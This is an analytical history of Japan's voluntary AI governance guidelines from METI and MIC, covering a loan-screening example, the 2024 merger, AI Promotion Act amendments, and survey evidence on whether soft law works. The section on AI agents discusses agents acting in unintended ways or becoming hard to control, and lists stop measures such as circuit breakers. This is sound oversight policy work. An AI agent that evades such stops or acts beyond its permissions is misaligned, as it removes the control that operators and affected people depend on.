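METI published version 1.1 on 28 January 2022, after receiving opinions on the first version. Its definitions and action targets differ from those in the expert group's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* (2021) in three ways. METI added the words "as a business" to the definitions of developers, operators and data providers, which makes it clearer that the guidelines are for commercial activity. It told companies to respect the principle of fair competition when they share information with each other. It added non-governmental organisations and labour unions to the outsiders whose opinions a company should consider seeking. The four points at which a company may decline stayed the same.

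### The case against general binding rules

On the day it released version 1.0, METI published *AI Governance in Japan*, in which the expert group explained why the guidelines were voluntary. The group considered "horizontal" regulation, meaning binding requirements for AI across all sectors, "unnecessary at the moment". The European Commission had proposed such a law in April 2021, with the strictest requirements for high-risk systems.

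The group preferred to agree on goals and let companies find ways to reach them, partly because legislators struggle to keep up with AI and detailed rules can block useful inventions. METI revised its own guidelines within seven months, which offers some support for the claim that voluntary guidance can be updated quickly, although the revision was small.

The group also argued that the same technology can be harmless in one place and troubling in another. Facial recognition that unlocks a phone protects its owner, who can choose not to use it, but cameras that follow everyone in a city centre raise different questions. The group therefore wanted any binding rules to apply to particular uses, and it preferred to leave cars and health care to the authorities that already regulate them. It favoured soft law, which 14 EU member states had also called for in October 2020.

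The evidence for the conclusion was weaker. The group relied on industry opinion and on a plan to improve consumers' understanding of AI through a government handbook. Companies know the costs of regulation well, but they have an interest in avoiding it. The group acknowledged that better-informed consumers would not be enough unless companies also gave them suitable information.

The report summarises an answer that critics of a light approach had already given. In June 2020 the University of Vienna, the University of Freiburg and the European Law Institute, responding to the European Commission's plans, argued that existing law on product safety and liability, extended where necessary, could deal with physical risks (death, injury and damage to property). They thought social risks such as discrimination, manipulation and exploitation needed new rules for AI. BEUC, the European consumer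 organisation, objected that the Commission's plan to regulate only high-risk AI was too narrow.

The expert group did not refute this argument, and its list of unsolved problems strengthens it. The group conceded that companies might have too little incentive to use voluntary guidelines, and mentioned extra points in government procurement as a possible remedy. In 2016, MIC's secretariat had made a similar proposal to use procurement. The group also suggested a survey to monitor use of the guidelines. It cited another METI study group's warning that victims may get no compensation if nobody can establish whose negligence caused the damage, or if the provider cannot pay.

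On balance, the group made a good case against a single set of detailed rules for all AI, but a much weaker one against binding rules on discrimination. A car accident is visible, and regulators already have rules for cars, but people may never find out that an AI treated them unfairly.

### A loan-screening system

Lending is a good test of these texts, because it involves a social risk and MIC used it as an example. In the 2018 draft, a vendor develops a system that screens loan applications, sells it to a bank and keeps it updated. The bank uses it to decide on loans. The three parties have different roles in each text:

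| Party | MIC draft, 2018 | MIC guidelines, 2019 | METI guidelines, 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Developer and AI service provider | Developer and AI service provider | AI system developer |
| Bank | End user (business user) | Business user | AI system operator |
| Applicant | Indirect user | Third party, by the definition | No role of their own |

In 2018 an "indirect user" was someone who received a service from an organisation that used AI. The conference dropped this class in 2019. The applicant now fits best among third parties, whose rights and interests are affected by other people's use of AI. The applicant is not an "AI system user", which METI defined as someone who uses a system without being responsible for running it, because the bank uses the system and the applicant only receives its decision. In 2024 the ministries settled on three business roles: developers,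 providers and business users.

In 2018, MIC's conference asked much the same of the vendor and the bank. It said both should consider the applicant's privacy, check for bias by race, religion or gender, and think about when a person should review the AI's judgment. It named finance as a field where both might have to make the AI's judgments explainable. They might also have to tell applicants that they use AI, describe its risks and set up a consultation desk. The conference did not specify in which cases or how far these expectations would apply.

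METI divided the work between the vendor and the bank more clearly. A vendor following its sample questions would change one attribute of an applicant at a time, such as gender, and see how much the result changed. It would warn the bank about results outside the acceptable range and offer a more explainable model, even if that model was less accurate. The bank would make sure it understood the warnings, monitor inputs and outputs, and check whether its applicants had become so different from the people in the training data that the system needed retraining.

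Even a careful vendor has to decide what fairness means. The expert group cited Fujitsu research that found the standard of fairness in AI loan screening differed between Japan, the United States and Britain. A system could therefore pass a fairness test in one country and fail in another.

Suppose the bank rejects an application. Under the 2019 guidelines, the applicant can hope to learn that the bank used AI and to receive a reason. The conference defined accountability as including an explanation and, where necessary, compensation. The applicant's position is less certain under METI's guidelines. Under action target 3-1-2, operators should give information and a contact point to "AI system users", and the applicant probably doesn't count as an AI system user.

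The applicant cannot enforce any of this through the guidelines. The bank may refuse to explain, MIC's transparency principle does not require anyone to disclose the algorithm or training data, and neither ministry named an authority to hear complaints. Any enforceable claim must rest on other laws. METI's expert group pointed to amendments to Japan's personal information law that prohibited improper use of personal data and made it easier to demand that a company stop using or delete it. But deleting the data would not give the applicant an explanation or reverse the rejection.

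## The merger of 2024 and what followed

By 2023 a Japanese company that wanted to follow the government's advice on AI had to read three sets of guidelines, two from MIC and one from METI. All three applied to a company that both built and used an AI system, and the two ministries divided the roles differently. The guidelines also predated November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) to a wide public.

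The AI Strategy Council, a panel of government advisers led by Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, prompted the merger. MIC's *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the "(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024) reports that the council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues* of 26 May 2023 pointed to the need to revise the guidelines because generative AI was spreading. The council wanted to promote AI but also to have "guardrails" against its risks, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* ("On the AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.0"), a presentation by METI official Iino (2024).

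The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima the same month, and their summit led to the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on international rules for generative AI. By December 2023 the G7 had agreed on guiding principles for everyone who works with AI, and on further principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. Japan, which had left the 2016 Takamatsu meeting without any agreed principles, now had to fit its domestic guidelines to a text that the whole G7 accepted.

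### From the draft to version 1.0

METI set up a new expert group under Toshiya Watanabe, who had also chaired its earlier one. MIC again used the Conference toward AI Network Society, still under Osamu Sudo. MIC and METI's *合同会議 議事概要* (2024) ("Summary of the joint meeting"), the minutes of the panels' joint meeting on 14 March 2024, lists the consulting firms PwC and Boston Consulting Group as part of the secretariat.

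The ministries released a draft in December 2023 and took comments from 20 January to 19 February 2024. They received 3,947 opinions, 3,506 from individuals and 441 from 47 organisations. About 60% concerned copyright, according to MIC and METI's *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方について* (2024) ("On the opinions on the draft AI Guidelines for Business and our views"). Many feared that companies would train AI on creators' work without permission, or that AI would closely imitate a living artist's style. Others wanted to keep the existing law because it helps developers.

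Voluntary guidelines could not settle the dispute over copyright. The ministries wrote that companies should obey copyright and other intellectual property law, which they were already required to do, and noted that the government was still discussing the subject.

About half of the remaining opinions asked for clearer or fuller wording, and the other half concerned AI policy in general. The ministries' replies, *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方* (2024) ("Opinions on the draft AI Guidelines for Business and our views"), show that industry won several changes of tone. The draft had told all companies using AI to recognise a duty to improve human society with it. After industry groups called this excessive for soft law, the ministries asked companies only to be conscious of using AI for that purpose. The business federation Keidanren and the electronics association JEITA also asked the ministries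 to distinguish more clearly between local laws abroad and the wishes of stakeholders. The ministries agreed that companies should obey the laws, but only "expected" them to respond to the wishes.

Comments from the software lobby BSA and Japan's AI Governance Association included a request to define high-risk uses, such as decisions about jobs, credit and medical care, and to have companies assess the impact of such systems. The ministries replied that they would consider this in later updates. They gave the same answer to companies that wanted the guidelines to use the OECD's definition of AI.

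The Japan Association of New Economy, which had opposed certification in 2017, did not give a final verdict on the text. It asked whether the text would promote AI or obstruct industry, and noted that the document was non-binding but included some requirements of existing law. The ministries published version 1.0 on 19 April 2024.

### How the guidelines work

The main part of the AI Guidelines for Business covers the kind of society Japan wants ("why") and what companies should do ("what"), and the appendix covers methods ("how"). The guidelines address three roles: AI developers, who build AI models and systems; AI providers, who put them into products or services; and AI business users, who use them in their work. One company can have several roles, and public bodies can have these roles too.

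MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0"* (2024) lists ten common principles. Seven are tasks for each company: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, and accountability. The other three (education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation) require cooperation with the rest of society.

Separate parts of the guidelines then apply the principles to each role. To limit bias, for example, a developer should train its model on representative data. The provider should regularly check inputs, outputs and the reasons for the AI's decisions. The business user should watch for bias in what it enters and take responsibility for deciding whether to act on the result. If it uses AI to assess a person, it should also offer a help desk and have a human make a reasonable judgment. Both would help the rejected loan applicant, although the applicant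 could not insist on either.

How much a company does to prevent harm depends on how large and how likely that harm is. The ministries call this a risk-based approach, but they did not divide uses into classes of risk. When respondents asked what counted as "excessive" precaution, the ministries answered that it depended on the model and the service. Each company still sets its own level of care, as it did under METI's 2022 text.

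A checklist and a worked example of an AI used in hiring help companies apply the guidelines. Susumu Hirano, who had led the drafting in 2017, compared the checklist to the sheet of key terms that customers receive before signing a contract. The checklist shows the important points at a glance, and readers can look up the rest.

Companies involved with the most advanced AI, including leading generative models, have twelve further points from the Hiroshima AI Process to follow, as far as these fit their role. Developers should assess and reduce risks before and after release, publish their systems' abilities and limits, share information about incidents, and label AI-generated content where this is technically feasible. The ministries wrote that companies "should comply" with these points, but set no penalty for failing to do so.

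### What the ministries kept and dropped

| Origin | What the 2024 guidelines contain | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| MIC's guidelines for developers, 2017 | Safety, security, privacy, transparency, accountability; collaboration between systems, now under innovation | Controllability and user assistance are not separate principles |
| MIC's guidelines for users, 2019 | Fairness; proper use and data quality, now mainly under safety | Consumers and data providers are no longer addressed |
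| METI's guidelines for management, 2022 | The cycle of agile governance; hypothetical cases | Data providers are no longer addressed |
| Social Principles, 2019 | Human-centricity, education, fair competition, innovation | Principles for society became principles for companies |
| New in 2024 | Twelve points for advanced AI; measures against AI-generated disinformation | |

The narrower audience makes the guidelines simpler and places responsibility for data on the companies that obtain and use it. Some respondents objected to leaving out private users and people harmed by AI. The ministries kept both groups outside the scope, but added that the guidelines would describe what companies need to do for them.

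Controllability had stopped being a separate principle in 2019, and the ministries did not restore it. Their outline mentions human intervention mainly as a way to prevent unfair results and to judge individuals properly. Such intervention controls single decisions, but in 2016 MIC's study group had also worried about systems going out of control. The twelve points for advanced AI come closer to addressing that worry because they cover risks throughout a system's life, but none mentions a way to stop a system.

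### AI agents bring control back

The ministries call the guidelines a "living document". They issued version 1.01 on 22 November 2024 and version 1.1 on 28 March 2025. Version 1.2, issued on 31 March 2026, was the first to define AI agents and physical AI, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun in *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026) ("AI Guidelines for Business: new version next March"). An AI agent senses its environment and acts autonomously to reach a goal. Physical AI takes in information from sensors, makes its own decisions and acts on the material world, as a robot does.

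These systems made control a practical matter again. Version 1.2 added the risks that an autonomous AI might do something nobody intended and that complex mechanisms might make it hard to control. To reduce these risks, the ministries suggested having a person approve decisions and giving an agent only the permissions it needs.

By October 2026 the ministries' staff considered this advice too basic and poorly organised. They proposed dividing the work by role in the next version, due in late March 2027. The developer would build a "circuit breaker" that stops an agent when it behaves abnormally, the provider would monitor the whole service, and the business user would decide in advance how to stop it. For robots, the proposal includes emergency stop buttons, safety devices that work independently of the software, and tests in simulation. MIC's study group had listed emergency stops as an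 idea in 2016, and the new plan would also assign responsibility for them.

The list for business users is long, and a small firm may struggle to check an agent's logs and permissions regularly. The staff asked panel members whether any of the measures would be too difficult.

A separate working group has been revising the guidelines' chapter on risks since August 2026. Under its terms of reference, its papers should normally be published, but the secretariat's explanatory papers for all three meetings up to October remained secret, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026) ("Working group on AI risks moves to a draft classification after three meetings"). This secrecy is hard to reconcile with the ministries' promise to develop the text with the public.

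### The AI Promotion Act of 2025

Japan's parliament passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology, usually called the AI Promotion Act, in 2025, and it took full effect that September. Any duties it places on companies carry no penalty. Article 16 requires the government to collect information on AI, analyse cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and respond with guidance, advice or other necessary measures.

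The Act did not make the AI Guidelines for Business binding. MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) explains that on 19 December 2025 the government's AI Strategic Headquarters adopted another voluntary guideline under Article 13 of the Act, this one for everyone involved with AI. Companies again had more than one general text to consult, less than two years after the merger.

The public had seven days to comment on the outline of that guideline and another seven on the draft, compared with 31 days in 2024. Opinions on the outline included calls for rules with penalties and for compulsory labels on AI-generated content, according to the Cabinet Office's *「指針骨子」に対する意見募集の結果概要* (2025) ("Summary of opinions on the outline of the guideline"). Some comments on the draft objected that tracing the owners of huge amounts of data would hold back innovation and said the government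 should leave the matter to companies.

### Who uses the guidelines

MIC surveyed members of five industry associations in October and November 2025. Of the companies that replied, 81% knew the guidelines and 46% used them, compared with 79% and 40% a year earlier. *AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケートの結果 概要* (2026) ("Overview of the company survey on the AI Guidelines for Business") lists the associations. They include the Japan Deep Learning Association and the AI Governance Association, whose members have a special interest in the subject, so the figures probably overstate how well Japanese businesses in general know the guidelines.

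The increase in use is weak evidence too. MIC approached only three associations for its October 2024 survey and aimed for about 50 replies, according to its *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024) ("Results of the survey on the spread of the guidelines and the state of AI governance"). In a sample of that size, six percentage points amount to three companies. In October 2026 the ministries began a wider survey of 32 industry bodies and local governments, which should provide better evidence.

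Some companies have described how they use the guidelines. LINE Yahoo, an internet company, told MIC's panel that it refers to them when turning general policies into internal rules. It also has a consultation desk and compulsory training for all staff. But it created its AI ethics department in October 2023, six months before version 1.0, so the guidelines cannot have been the original reason for the department. The appendix contains eleven accounts by companies, and the ministries acknowledge that most come from technology firms and from developers or providers.

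The government also took the guidelines into account in its May 2025 guideline on buying and using generative AI. In 2026 ASPIC, an association of cloud service providers, began certifying services that disclose, for example, which AI model they use and whether they train on customers' data. ASPIC says it based the scheme on government policy, chiefly the guidelines. The scheme is a limited, non-government form of the third-party certification that MIC's secretariat proposed in 2016.

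### Are voluntary rules enough?

In version 1.2, the ministries defend soft law by arguing, as METI's expert group did in 2021, that legislation is slow and puts innovation at risk. At the joint meeting in March 2024, panel member Yoshinaga told companies that had complained of too many demands that the checklists and cases were only examples and that they could start with what they were able to do.

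Hirano told the meeting that he had described Japan abroad as a country where "soft law works", citing the people who wore masks during the COVID-19 pandemic without being legally required to. He added that companies still had to prove this for AI by following the guidelines. The comparison is limited because bias in an AI system, unlike a missing mask, is hard to notice from outside.

Another panel member, Shimamura, pointed out at the same meeting that a company can ignore soft law even when it handles high-risk AI. Shimamura proposed incentives such as official recognition, which METI already gives to companies that do well in digital transformation. Some comments on the draft also objected that guidelines are unfair because Japanese companies tend to treat them as binding in practice, while foreign companies tend to feel no obligation, so the careful firms bear the costs.

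Ogawa (2024) interviewed companies and surveyed citizens for *ＡＩ規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望* ("Prospects for AI regulation in light of a survey of Japanese businesses and citizens"). Both groups widely accepted that rules should become stricter as risk increases. This supports the guidelines' risk-based approach, but it does not show that people want the rules for the highest risks to remain voluntary.

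By November 2026 the government was preparing to go beyond voluntary rules for one class of AI. On 18 November a Cabinet Office working group published a draft outline for amending the AI Promotion Act. The draft, described in Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) ("Draft outline for AI Act review limits penalties to those who ignore reporting duties or orders"), would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. It concerns AI that criminals could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism, for example with biological or nuclear weapons, and AI whose unexpected behaviour could seriously disrupt society. Foreign services would be covered if enough people in Japan used them.

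The working group reported that some companies had refused to cooperate with government investigations under Article 16. These refusals are stronger evidence against relying on goodwill than the surveys are for it, because the government had asked the companies directly. The outline does not name the companies or say how many refused.

AI companies, which have an interest in the outcome, disagreed about the remedy. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the working group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient", and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, which would include Anthropic. It also wanted reports under the Hiroshima AI Process to count towards any legal reporting duty. By March 2026, 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese companies, had submitted such reports voluntarily. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that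 apply before a model is released.

Under the working group's outline, a company would face a penalty only for ignoring the government's demands for reports or its safety instructions, not for how it developed or used AI. The outline does not specify how capable an AI must be to fall under the new duties, how heavy the penalties would be, or when the government would send a bill to parliament. For other risks, the working group wants to keep relying on existing laws and guidelines.
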